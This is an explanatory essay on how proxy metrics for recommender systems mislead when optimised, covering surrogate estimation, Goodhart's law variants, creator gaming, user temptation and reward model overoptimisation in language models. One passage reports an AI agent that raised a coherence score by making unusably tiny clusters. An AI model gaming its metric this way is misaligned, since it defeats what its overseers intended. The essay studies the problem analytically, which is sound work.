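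Zhang and colleagues argue that faster testing is worth the missed launches. If Netflix found 65% of the winners, it would need about 53% more experiments to get the same gains, and cutting tests from two months to two weeks makes room for up to 300% more. Their argument depends on extra experiments requiring few resources and on there being enough good ideas to test.

The test was also easier than forecasting only future days, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days, so 22% of the outcome was already known. The paper doesn't name the outcome, but describes it as something Netflix observes for each user every day, which isn't true of survey answers.

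The workshop's experts agreed that an auto-surrogate is often hard to outperform. This is useful for retention, since a platform can measure early visits for everyone, but much less so for surveys, which collect few answers in total and even fewer early on.

### How shared noise misleads

A platform that runs thousands of A/B tests can treat each one as a data point, with an estimated effect on watch time, likes and survey answers. If tests that raised likes also tended to raise satisfaction, likes are a good proxy for how future changes will affect satisfaction. Since each test is randomised, lasting differences between heavy and light users no longer drive the result.

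Chance differences between the treatment and control groups can still push the estimated effects on viewing and ratings in the same direction. If people in the treatment group happen to be slightly more enthusiastic, they will watch more and give better ratings, even if the change had no effect on either.

Suppose the true effects on a behaviour and on an outcome each have variance 1 across tests, with a correlation of 0.2. The noise in each estimate has variance 4, and the two noises have a correlation of 0.8. Variances and covariances add up:

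$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}5&3.4\\3.4&5\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{observed}}=\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}1&0.2\\0.2&1\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{true effects}}+\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix}4&3.2\\3.2&4\end{pmatrix}}_{\text{noise}}$$

The observed correlation is $3.4/5=0.68$, so a poor proxy looks like a good one. Even ten thousand tests of this size would only estimate the misleading 0.68 more precisely. Larger tests reduce the error. With 16 times as many users in each test, the noise variance drops to 0.25 and the observed correlation to 0.32.

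The observed correlation can also have the wrong sign. If the true correlation were −0.2, the observed one would be $(3.2-0.2)/5=0.6$. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes how this could happen with clickbait. People who click more may also buy more, which makes the noise positively correlated, but changes that make items more like clickbait raise clicks and lower purchases.

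A platform can see the problem by running placebo tests. It randomly relabels users as treated or control, so that there is no true effect on anything, and then correlates the estimated effects. In the example, the correlation would be 0.8.

### Removing the noise

The most direct remedy is to subtract the noise. Because a platform has millions of ordinary users, it can estimate very accurately how watch time and the outcome vary together among them. That estimate gives the noise matrix for a test of any size, and subtracting this matrix from the observed one leaves the matrix of true effects. Bibaut and colleagues use this method at Netflix. It assumes the noise has the same structure in every test.

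Another method randomly splits the users in each test into two halves. The halves share the true effect but have independent noise, so the platform can compare the estimated effect on watch time in one half with the estimated effect on the outcome in the other. In the example, the covariance between these estimates averages 0.2, the correct value. Bibaut and colleagues' jackknife extends the split as far as possible by comparing each user with everyone else in the same test. It works even if the noise differs between tests, but takes a lot of computation.

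They also test a method from econometrics that is more precise than subtracting the noise when the behaviours carry the whole effect of a change, but can be badly biased when they don't. Subtracting the noise is safer because even then it recovers the part of the effect that passes through the behaviours, provided that the rest of the effect is unrelated to how much each change moves the behaviours.

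Across 96 comparisons at Netflix, the apparent slope between a short-term and a long-term measure was about 50% steeper when the researchers kept a million users per test than when they kept 15 million. Subtracting the noise cut the typical bias by about 63%. The researchers don't name either measure.

Survey outcomes bring a somewhat different problem. The answers come from few people, so their noise is large but probably has less in common with the noise in everyone's watch time. Suppose that each test yields 20,000 answers per group, half of them satisfied. The standard error of the difference is then 0.5 percentage points. If a 1% rise in watch time truly lowers satisfaction by 0.1 points, no single test will reveal it. But if the effects on watch time have a standard deviation of 1% across 400 such tests, and the platform measures them accurately, it can estimate the slope to within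 a standard error of

$$\frac{0.5}{1\times\sqrt{400}}=0.025$$

and the 0.1 stands out clearly. The observed correlation would still be only about −0.2, because most of the scatter in the answers is noise. Old tests that were each useless for measuring satisfaction can therefore be valuable together, if the platform attached surveys to them.

### Weights that depend on the size of the test

A proxy has to follow the outcome, and it also has to move enough for a test to detect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, combine the two requirements in one number. If $\Delta^P$ and $\Delta^N$ are the true effects on the proxy and the long-term outcome, and $\hat\Delta^P$ is the estimate from a test, they define proxy quality as

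$$\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N,\hat\Delta^P)=\frac{\operatorname{corr}(\Delta^N,\Delta^P)}{\sqrt{1+\text{noise variance}/\operatorname{Var}(\Delta^P)}}$$

The numerator measures how well the proxy follows the outcome, and the denominator penalises noise. Suppose that saving a video has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome but is rare, so its noise variance is 15 times the variance of its true effects. Clicks have a true correlation of only 0.4, but their noise variance equals the variance of their true effects. Saves then have a quality of $0.8/\sqrt{16}=0.20$ and clicks $0.4/\sqrt2=0.28$, so clicks are the better proxy. In a test with 15 times as many users, the quality of saves rises to 0.57 and that of clicks to only 0.39, so the best proxy depends on the size of the test.

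Tripuraneni and colleagues fit a hierarchical model to separate true effects from noise. It treats the true effects of each test as draws from the same bell-shaped distribution, and the observed effects as those draws plus noise of known size. They then choose the combination of proxies with the highest quality. The calculation is the same as choosing the portfolio of shares with the best return for its risk, and it likewise avoids putting a lot of weight on two proxies that move together.

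They tried this on 307 A/B tests from a large recommender, with three proxies that experts had picked as relevant to long-term satisfaction. The table shows results on tests left out of the fitting. Sensitivity is the share of tests in which a proxy changed significantly. The proxy score is the number of tests in which the proxy and the long-term outcome both changed significantly in the same direction, minus the number in which they went in opposite directions, with the result rescaled.

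| Proxy | Sensitivity | Proxy score | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| New combination | 0.181 | 0.666 | 0.302 |
| Earlier combination | 0.182 | 0.611 | 0.279 |
| Best-aligned single proxy | 0.062 | 0.611 | 0.174 |
| Most sensitive single proxy | 0.368 | 0.222 | 0.258 |

The new combination is the best overall, but its quality of 0.302 is modest. Under the paper's model, a proxy with quality $\rho$ gives an estimate with the same sign as the true long-term effect with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, which is about 60% for the new combination. Acting only on significant results would raise this probability.

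In *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023) treat a proxy's sensitivity and its agreement with the long-term outcome as separate requirements. Across more than 300 tests on a large recommender, they found that more sensitive measures tended to agree less with the long-term outcome. They search for weighted combinations of measures on the Pareto frontier between sensitivity and agreement, and leave the final choice to people who know the product.

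The long-term outcome was daily active users, so this result is about retention. On more than 500 later tests, the chosen proxy was 8.5 times as sensitive as short-term daily active users. When the long-term figure changed significantly, the proxy detected the change 72% of the time, compared with about 40% for short-term daily active users, and never moved in the wrong direction. In other analyses, it did so in under 1% of tests. The method measures agreement without removing shared noise, so some combinations probably look better aligned than they are, but the later tests are a fair check on the final choice.

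#### Blending the proxy with the outcome

Sometimes a test measures the outcome, but too imprecisely to rely on. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows how to weight the effects on the proxy and the outcome in that case. In Netflix data from 15 tests, with clicks as the proxy and plays as the outcome, the best weight on clicks was 100% with fewer than about two million users per group. It fell to 52% at five million and about 10% at 25 million.

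Relying on the proxy alone gets riskier as tests grow, because extra users make the platform more certain about a change's effect on clicks when it wants to know the effect on plays. Some changes might raise or lower clicks without affecting plays. A small test would detect few of these effects, but a huge one would detect them all, and a platform that launches whatever raises clicks would launch about half of these changes.

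Netflix has also used 123 past tests to compare whole decision rules. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) estimates what several launch rules would have gained over those tests. A new proxy did better than the one in use, and Netflix adopted it.

### Retention, surveys and new kinds of change

Hardly any of this work uses survey answers as the outcome:

| Work | What the proxy or model had to match |
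|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | Hidden value, defined by "See less often" |
| Maghakian and colleagues | Clicks, likes and dislikes |
| Zhang and colleagues (Netflix) | An unnamed daily measure over 63 days |
| Bibaut and colleagues | An unnamed long-term measure |
| Tripuraneni and colleagues | An unnamed long-term outcome |
| Zito and colleagues | Daily active users (retention) |
| Chou | Plays |

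The statistics would work the same way for survey answers, but the success rates may not carry over. A behaviour that predicts whether people return needn't predict whether they are glad they watched. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe thought that active behaviours, such as bookmarking a post, following its author or writing a long comment, deserve the most weight when the goal is long-term retention. Some participants' platforms had also found that predicted survey answers correlate with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence for this.

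Old tests also have to resemble the new one. Autoplay and better recommendations can both raise watch time but have opposite effects on satisfaction, so a slope estimated from a mixture of the two is wrong for both. Sigerson and colleagues report general agreement that a surrogate works only for the kind of change it was fitted on, so one fitted on notification tests could badly mislead a ranking team. Old tests are also a biased sample, because companies stop obviously harmful ones early and so have little data on the early signs of a serious decline in the outcome. A platform also needs at least as many long tests as the surrogate has measures, and many platforms don't have enough.

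For these reasons, the experts preferred simple surrogates whose movements a team can explain. They also preferred surrogates fitted on experiments to those fitted on ordinary logs. They saw no way to validate any surrogate without running at least a few long experiments.

A surrogate can also stop working when people start optimizing for it. One participant described a company whose past tests show that activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team that needs a good result can raise day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days. But the past relationship came from people who returned on their own, so it may not hold for people who tapped on a reminder.

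## Why optimising a proxy pulls it away from welfare

Day 7 activity stops predicting later activity when a team uses reminders to raise it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

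The law covers several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four:

- **Regressional:** choosing the items with the highest proxy also favours items whose proxy is too high by mistake.
- **Extremal:** choosing extreme values of the proxy leads to kinds of items that were rare or absent in the data, where the old relationship no longer holds.
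- **Causal:** someone raises the proxy by a route that doesn't raise the thing it used to indicate.
- **Adversarial:** other people, such as video creators, adapt to the proxy for their own ends.

*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful and that Goodhart's original law wasn't about the regressional one. The distinctions are still useful to a platform because each mechanism has a different remedy.

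### Selecting for errors

Let $V$ be a video's true value to the user and $X$ an error independent of it. The platform sees only the proxy $U=V+X$. Suppose both $V$ and $X$ follow a normal distribution, and measure each from its mean. Among videos with proxy $p$, the probability of a true value $v$ is then proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{v^2}{2\operatorname{Var}(V)}-\frac{(p-v)^2}{2\operatorname{Var}(X)}\right)$$

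The first term favours values near the average, and the second favours values near $p$. Completing the square shows that this is another normal distribution, with mean

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid U=p]=p\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(V)}{\operatorname{Var}(V)+\operatorname{Var}(X)}$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is error. For example, suppose both variances are 1 and the platform shows the video with the highest proxy out of 100. That video's proxy will be about 3.5 points above average, but its value will be only about 1.8 points above average. If the platform knew the true values, it could choose a video whose value was about 2.5 points above average.

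The platform overestimates its gain here, but the gain is real and would be larger if it chose from 1,000 videos. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that expected value always rises with the proxy in this model. If users become worse off as the proxy rises, something other than independent normal error must be responsible.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents, says regressional errors seem the easiest kind to beat, since Bayesian statistics provides the correction. To apply it, the platform multiplies each prediction by the fraction in the formula, which shrinks the prediction towards the average. This changes the order of the videos only if some predictions are noisier than others. Suppose the variance of true value is 1. A video by a new creator has a prediction of 3 with an error variance of 4, so its expected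 value is $3/5=0.6$. A video of a familiar kind has a prediction of 1 with an error variance of 0.25, so its expected value is $1/1.25=0.8$ and it should rank higher.

A well-calibrated satisfaction model has in effect already shrunk its predictions, so they don't overestimate satisfaction on average. But platforms can test calibration only on videos that the old ranker showed. A new ranker will show some videos that the old one didn't, and the model's errors on those could be much larger.

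### When a few errors are enormous

The outcome is worse if a few errors are very large. Suppose true value has a standard deviation of 1 and the proxy matches it exactly, except that a logging fault adds 20 points to the score of one video in 1,000. The affected videos are otherwise ordinary. The table shows what happens as the platform becomes more selective.

| Videos shown | Share that are faulty | Average true value |
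|---|---|---|
| All | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% by proxy | 1% | 1.7 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.4 |
| Top 0.2% | 50% | 1.7 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 0 |

Being more selective helps at first, but eventually faulty videos make up most of what the platform selects, and users are no better off than if it had chosen at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can happen without a separate group of faulty items if the error is heavy-tailed. This means that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential:

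$$\lim_{x\to\infty}e^{tx}\,P(X>x)=\infty\quad\text{for every }t>0$$

Suppose the error is independent of value, satisfies a slightly stronger version of this condition, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does. Then, as the platform raises the threshold $c$ that the proxy must pass,

$$\lim_{c\to\infty}\mathbb{E}[V\mid V+X\ge c]=\mathbb{E}[V]$$

A huge proxy score must come from a huge value or a huge error, and a huge error is far more likely. Videos that pass the threshold therefore have ordinary values on average. If the error is instead independent of value and sufficiently light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected value of these videos rises without limit as the threshold rises.

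El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise find that the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal is critical. They call the law "weak" when further optimisation is useless and "strong" when it does harm. In the table, the gain vanishes but users don't end up below average. They would end up below average only if the errors favoured bad videos, as would happen if misleading titles both raised watch time and annoyed people.

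Developers often try to limit such damage by penalising the KL divergence between the new policy and the old one. Kwa and colleagues show that this may not help when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the old policy shows a video once in a million recommendations, and a fault logs each view of it as 10,000 minutes. If the new policy shows it once in 1,000, the video's contribution to average watch time rises from 0.01 to 10 minutes per recommendation. The KL divergence is only about 0.006, about the same as between a fair coin and one that lands heads 55% of the time. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, but the penalty would do little to prevent it.

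Kwa and colleagues tested two open-source models that score language model outputs, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. That isn't evidence about watch time, which could easily have a heavy tail, for instance because people fall asleep with autoplay on. A predicted probability of satisfaction can't exceed 1, so it can't produce enormous errors by itself. But if a ranker multiplies it by predicted minutes, the product can still be enormous.

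Capping watch time limits the damage from any one error, but it doesn't correct many moderate errors in the same direction. It also hides the difference between a film someone enjoyed for three hours and one they left after an hour.

### Moving outside the training data

A model can be accurate on all the videos in its data and wrong about the ones a new ranker will choose. Suppose that the share of satisfied viewers depends on a video's length $L$ in minutes as follows:

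$$50+2L-0.05L^2$$

If the survey answers cover only videos of up to ten minutes, a straight line, $50.8+1.5L$, fits them to within one percentage point. The predictions diverge from the truth for longer videos:

| Length | Predicted satisfied | Truly satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 58% | 59% |
| 10 minutes | 66% | 65% |
| 20 minutes | 81% | 70% |
| 30 minutes | 96% | 65% |

A ranker that relies on this line will place 30-minute videos above 20-minute ones, even though the longer videos satisfy fewer people. More answers about short videos would make the line more precise but would not correct this error.

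Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. The same relationship holds everywhere, but the data don't show its full shape. They distinguish it from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself changes beyond some point. For example, people might play very long videos as background noise, and be satisfied with three hours of rain sounds for reasons unrelated to what makes a good ten-minute video.

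The remedy is to stay near the policy that the platform has already tested. The platform could let the average video length rise by two minutes, collect new survey answers, and then go further. This gives up some gains, since a platform that never goes past ten minutes won't discover that 20 is best. It also requires a suitable measure of the distance between policies, because two rankings could have the same average video length but differ greatly in how much anger or gossip they show.

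### Raising a behaviour without its cause

People who save a video to watch again were usually satisfied with it. Suppose a platform counts 20 saves per 1,000 views, 18 of them from satisfied users. A product team then makes the app automatically save every video a user finishes. Saves rise to 500 per 1,000 views, 300 of them from satisfied users. The share of saves that come from satisfied users falls from 90% to 60%, although users watch the same videos and like them as much as before.

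Saves used to indicate satisfaction because a video's usefulness led to both. Manheim and Garrabrant call the team's mistake metric manipulation, which means setting the measure directly without changing its causes. They also describe intervening on a variable on the causal path from the goal to the measure. For example, if satisfied people save videos because they notice the save button, making the button flash raises saves without making anyone more satisfied.

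Causal errors of this kind occur only when the platform intervenes. If it doesn't change the button and recommends videos that people have often saved, it selects videos with the common cause, so the saves are still informative.

An A/B test would reveal that automatic saving does nothing for satisfaction, provided that it measures survey answers and not just a surrogate.

### Creators who adapt

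Video creators also respond to what a platform rewards. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model this as a game. Each creator chooses a level of quality $Q$ and a level of clickbait or other tricks $G$. In one version of the model,

$$\text{engagement}=Q+G,\qquad\text{cost}=Q+\gamma G,\qquad\text{benefit to user}=Q-\frac{G}{t}+\alpha$$

Both quality and tricks raise engagement, but tricks take less effort because $\gamma$ is below 1. The user's tolerance for tricks is $t$, and $\alpha$ is the benefit of a video that took no effort. Users won't watch a video if its benefit to them is negative, and the platform shows the most engaging video among those the user is willing to watch.

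Suppose that $\gamma=0.1$, $t=1$ and $\alpha=1$, and that two creators each spend 0.65:

| | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest creator | 0.65 | 0 | 0.65 | 1.65 |
| Clickbait creator | 0.50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0 |

The platform shows the clickbait. Its creator invests in quality only because users would otherwise refuse to watch so much clickbait. A creator who uses more tricks must therefore add more quality to offset them. In equilibrium, where no creator can gain by changing strategy, good videos have clickbait titles too.

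Users then get a benefit of at most 1, which is what a video made with no effort gives them, and any tricks reduce it. If the platform recommended videos at random, creators would have no reason to make any effort, and users would get exactly 1. Engagement ranking is therefore worse for these users than random recommendations.

Immorlica and colleagues also find that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people watch, because creators then use fewer tricks and need less quality to make up for them. They suggest that a platform might improve quality by being more open about its metric, which makes the metric easier to game. This goes against the common instinct to keep ranking formulas secret. The suggestion assumes that users can judge a video before they watch it. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and clickbait often works because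 users can't judge a video in advance.

The model's main prediction has weak empirical support. In a dataset with survey responses from 1,730 Twitter users, posts whose authors seemed angrier had more likes, with a correlation of 0.13 in engagement-ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Immorlica and colleagues treat anger as the trick and likes as a measure of quality. But likes are a form of engagement, so the correlation may only show that anger attracts likes.

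Ranking by quality would remove the reward for clickbait, but platforms can't observe quality directly. They could rank by predicted survey answers, but creators would then have a reason to adapt to those. For example, if people's ratings depend heavily on how an experience ends, creators might concentrate their effort on the last ten seconds of a video. The relationship between a video's features and its survey answers would then change, even if users' tastes stayed the same.

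### Users with conflicting preferences

A proxy can also mislead when no creators are gaming it, because people don't always do what they want to do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* models a user as controlled by both an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and counts only system 2's preferences as welfare.

Each video is worth $v$ on average to system 2 while its interest lasts, and watching one means giving up something else worth $W$. After each video, system 2 remains interested with probability $q$. Once it has lost interest, the user would like to leave. But with probability $m$, a video is "moreish", meaning that system 1 automatically moves on to the next. The expected number of videos watched and the expected net benefit are

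$$\mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{m}{1-m},\qquad \mathbb{E}[S]=\frac{v-W}{1-q}-\frac{mW}{1-m}$$

The first term of each covers the time while system 2 is interested, and the second covers the time after that. If the net benefit would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all. With $v=2$ and $W=1$, the results are:

| Content | Videos watched | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| $q=0.8$, not moreish | 5 | 5 |
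| $q=0.8$, $m=0.5$ | 6 | 4 |
| $q=0.8$, $m=0.8$ | 9 | 1 |
| $q=0.8$, $m=5/6$ | 10 | 0 |
| $q=0.8$, $m=0.9$ | 0 | 0 |
| $q=8/9$, not moreish | 9 | 9 |

A session of nine videos can be worth 9 or 1 to the user, and the platform can't tell which from its length. If the platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with no benefit. The platform would see engagement rise steadily up to that setting, then fall to zero just beyond it because the user quits.

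In another version of the model, more moreish videos are also more valuable, so engagement and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge. The model is optimistic in assuming that users predict their own lapses perfectly and so never lose by opening the app. Real users who underestimate how long they will stay could end up worse off.

Survey answers might seem to solve this problem, but temptation can affect them too. In *Recommendation and Temptation* (Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck, 2025), every item has an enrichment $e$, its real worth to the user, and a temptation $\tau$, its immediate appeal. People choose the option with the highest

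$$\lambda_C\,e+(1-\lambda_C)\,\tau$$

and their ratings follow the same formula with a different weight, $\lambda_F$. The model assumes that $\lambda_F$ is larger than $\lambda_C$, so people pay more attention to real worth when they rate than when they choose. Here is an invented example with $\lambda_C=0.3$ and $\lambda_F=0.7$:

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score | Rating score |
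|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 10 | 0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Comedy | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Gossip video | 2 | 10 | 7.6 | 4.4 |
| Another app | 1 | 7 | 5.2 | 2.8 |

If the platform recommends only the documentary, which would get the best rating, the user opens another app and gets an enrichment of 1. If it recommends all three videos, the user picks the gossip and gets 2. The best strategy is to recommend only the comedy, which gives the user 6. So a platform that ranks by perfectly predicted ratings can still choose badly if it ignores how people will respond to its recommendations.

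Anwar and colleagues prove that the best strategy in their model is to choose, in each round, the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking the user's alternatives into account. The proof assumes that the platform knows every item's enrichment and temptation and how likely each alternative is. In practice, the platform has to estimate them from choices and ratings together. This would be simple if it knew both scores and the weights used in each. For the gossip video, $0.3e+0.7\tau=7.6$ and $0.7e+0.3\tau=4.4$ give $e=2$ and $\tau=10$. If both scores used the same weights, the two equations would contain the same information and the platform couldn't separate enrichment from temptation. That could be a problem for surveys that people answer with a quick tap while the video is still playing.

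In simulations and on MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, this approach outperformed recommenders that ignore temptation. It is better suited to services where people choose what to watch than to feeds that start the next item automatically.

### Value that the proxy leaves out

Even an accurate proxy can cause harm if it covers only part of what matters. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse an optimiser whose objective includes some attributes of value and omits others. In one example, a recommender's total value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community wellbeing. These attributes compete for users' limited attention, so their squares can't add up to more than 100.

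Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the proxy contains only revenue and engagement quality. The platform starts from a chronological feed with high diversity and wellbeing:

| Revenue and engagement quality, each | Diversity and wellbeing, each | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 16.0 |
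| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Total value rises until all four attributes are equal and then falls below its starting level. This example has no noise, gaming or temptation, and the platform measures both parts of its proxy perfectly.

The general theorem gives conditions under which such a decline is certain. Value must increase with every attribute, and raising one attribute must use up resources the others need. Any sufficiently large change to the world must also be either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states with a value of at least $u$ must be compact, which here means that no attribute can go to infinity within it. This condition holds, for example, if each attribute adds less and less value relative to the resources it uses. If at least one omitted attribute can also fall far enough, pushing any fixed, incomplete proxy towards its maximum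 eventually makes total value as low as you like.

The assumption that attributes compete is realistic, since an hour of gossip can't also be an hour of sleep. But the theorem applies to optimisation that continues indefinitely, whereas platforms stop and change their formulas. In the table, the incomplete proxy is a good guide to welfare for the first half of the optimisation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use this to find a remedy, which is to update the proxy as conditions change. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the extra value it brings per unit of resources:

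$$\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

where $U$ is total value, $C$ is resource use and $s_i$ is the attribute's level. In the example this equals $1/(2s_i)$. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement quality and only 0.07 for diversity and wellbeing, so revenue and engagement quality are the right things to raise. Once all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal, and the platform should stop. A proxy that was right a year ago can therefore be wrong now, even if nobody's values have changed. The guarantee of improvement requires the platform to update the proxy before the system has moved far, and requires the optimiser not to waste resources.

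Another remedy is to hold the omitted attributes constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This is hard to do for attributes that nobody measures, and community wellbeing is much harder to measure than revenue. An alternative is to add the missing attributes to the objective, but then the goals may conflict. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an AI agent that grouped items into a hierarchy of clusters. The agent improved the coherence score by creating more and more tiny clusters, which made the hierarchy unusable. The developers then limited the number of levels and added a measure of usability. In 15 runs with over 150 iterations, the agent never met all three usability criteria at once, which suggests that the trade-off was inherent in the problem.

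### A satisfaction model is also a proxy

Surveys add something that engagement omits, but a ranker almost never has the user's actual answer. It has a prediction, which can differ from welfare in two ways:

$$\text{welfare}-\text{prediction}=(\text{welfare}-\text{answer})+(\text{answer}-\text{prediction})$$

The first gap depends on the question and the person's judgement, and the second depends on the model and its data. Optimising the prediction can widen both.

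Suppose a platform has 1,000 candidate videos. The model correctly gives 100 of them a 95% chance of satisfying the user. It overrates another 50, giving them the same prediction because the people who disliked them rarely answered the survey. Overrated videos would make up only 5% of recommendations chosen at random, but they make up a third if the platform shows only videos with a 95% prediction. The model's average error across all the candidates is the same in both cases, but the ranker concentrates the errors in what people see.

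A cautious platform can train several models and trust a high prediction only if they agree. Suppose that five models give these predictions:

| | Five predictions | Mean | Mean minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.61 |
| Video B | 0.77, 0.76, 0.75, 0.74, 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Video A has the higher mean, but a cautious ranker shows video B. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) lists several studies in which pessimism or combinations of models reduced overoptimisation. According to the title of one of those studies, such combinations "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

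Comparing models doesn't reveal the errors they share. Five models trained on the same survey answers will all overrate the same 50 videos, and their agreement will look reassuring. Models with different inputs or training data would help more. Caution about uncertain predictions also works against new creators and unusual videos, whose predictions vary the most. If the platform never shows these videos, it never collects the survey answers that would reduce the uncertainty.

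*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper about testing search systems, warns that tuning to a single measure can worsen outcomes that matter to users. It recommends using several complementary measures along with human judgements of relevance.

### Overoptimisation curves

Researchers have measured the effect of optimising a learned proxy most carefully in language models. Developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model corresponds to a recommender's satisfaction model.

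In 2022 Gao and colleagues studied how true quality changes as this optimisation continues. Human judgements at that scale would have been too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

They measured the amount of optimisation as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the initial language model. One method was best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Its divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The other was reinforcement learning. The gold score followed a different formula for each:

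$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. In both formulas, $\alpha$ describes the initial gain and $\beta$ the later decline. Setting the derivatives to zero gives peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$ for best-of-$n$ and $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ for reinforcement learning. For example, if $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the best-of-$n$ score peaks at $d=2.5$, which corresponds to choosing from about 1,400 answers. Choosing from more makes the result worse, even though the proxy score continues to rise.

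Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then confirmed that it held up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mostly to extremal errors, since optimisation produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the problem. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

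A KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance. It only made the optimisation stop sooner, though the researchers caution that this could depend on their settings. They expect fresh labels to help more. If developers split the same total distance into $k$ rounds and train a new reward model before each, the formula predicts an extra gain of $\beta d\log k$. This assumes that the constants stay the same between rounds. Retraining would not reduce the purely regressional error.

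*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, by Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), later extended these results to DPO and similar methods. The reinforcement learning formula also fitted these methods, so training without a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimisation. The models also learned to rely on response length, and correcting for it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. EASQ's DPO-style preference loss may have the same problems.

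Aouad and colleagues worked out how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2\rho M)\}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $m$ normal draws is only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above average. Once $K$ exceeds $\log(1+2\rho M)$, moving further from the initial model can't raise the ceiling and risks overoptimisation.

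They tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$. Plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%, so the exact formula is less certain than the broad finding that returns to data diminish quickly. If the formula applied to surveys with $\rho=1$, going from 100,000 answers to a million would raise the ceiling by only about 9%.

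### What does not carry over to recommenders

The survey figure is only an illustration, because recommenders differ from the language models in these experiments. A language model can write new answers, but a recommender has to choose from existing videos, which limits how far it can optimise the proxy on any one day. Over months, however, creators make new videos in response to the ranking, and the experiments don't capture this change in the available choices.

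The theory behind the data limit also treats each answer's reward as unrelated to every other's. But satisfaction models work because similar videos get similar ratings, so one survey answer helps predict the ratings of many videos. These models may therefore learn faster than the formula implies.

Distance is also harder to define for a recommender. The experiments start from a fixed language model that gives every possible answer some probability. Platforms retrain their rankers constantly, and a ranker that always shows the highest-scoring video gives every other video a probability of zero. The KL divergence from such a ranker to one that picks a different video is infinite, however similar the two videos are. A platform can avoid this by adding some randomness, or by using random choice among the candidates as its reference. Relative to random choice, picking the best of 4,096 candidates,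 the most that Shopee scores per request, gives $d\approx2.7$. That is past the peak in the example above, but that example uses invented constants, and a recommender's may differ from a language model's.

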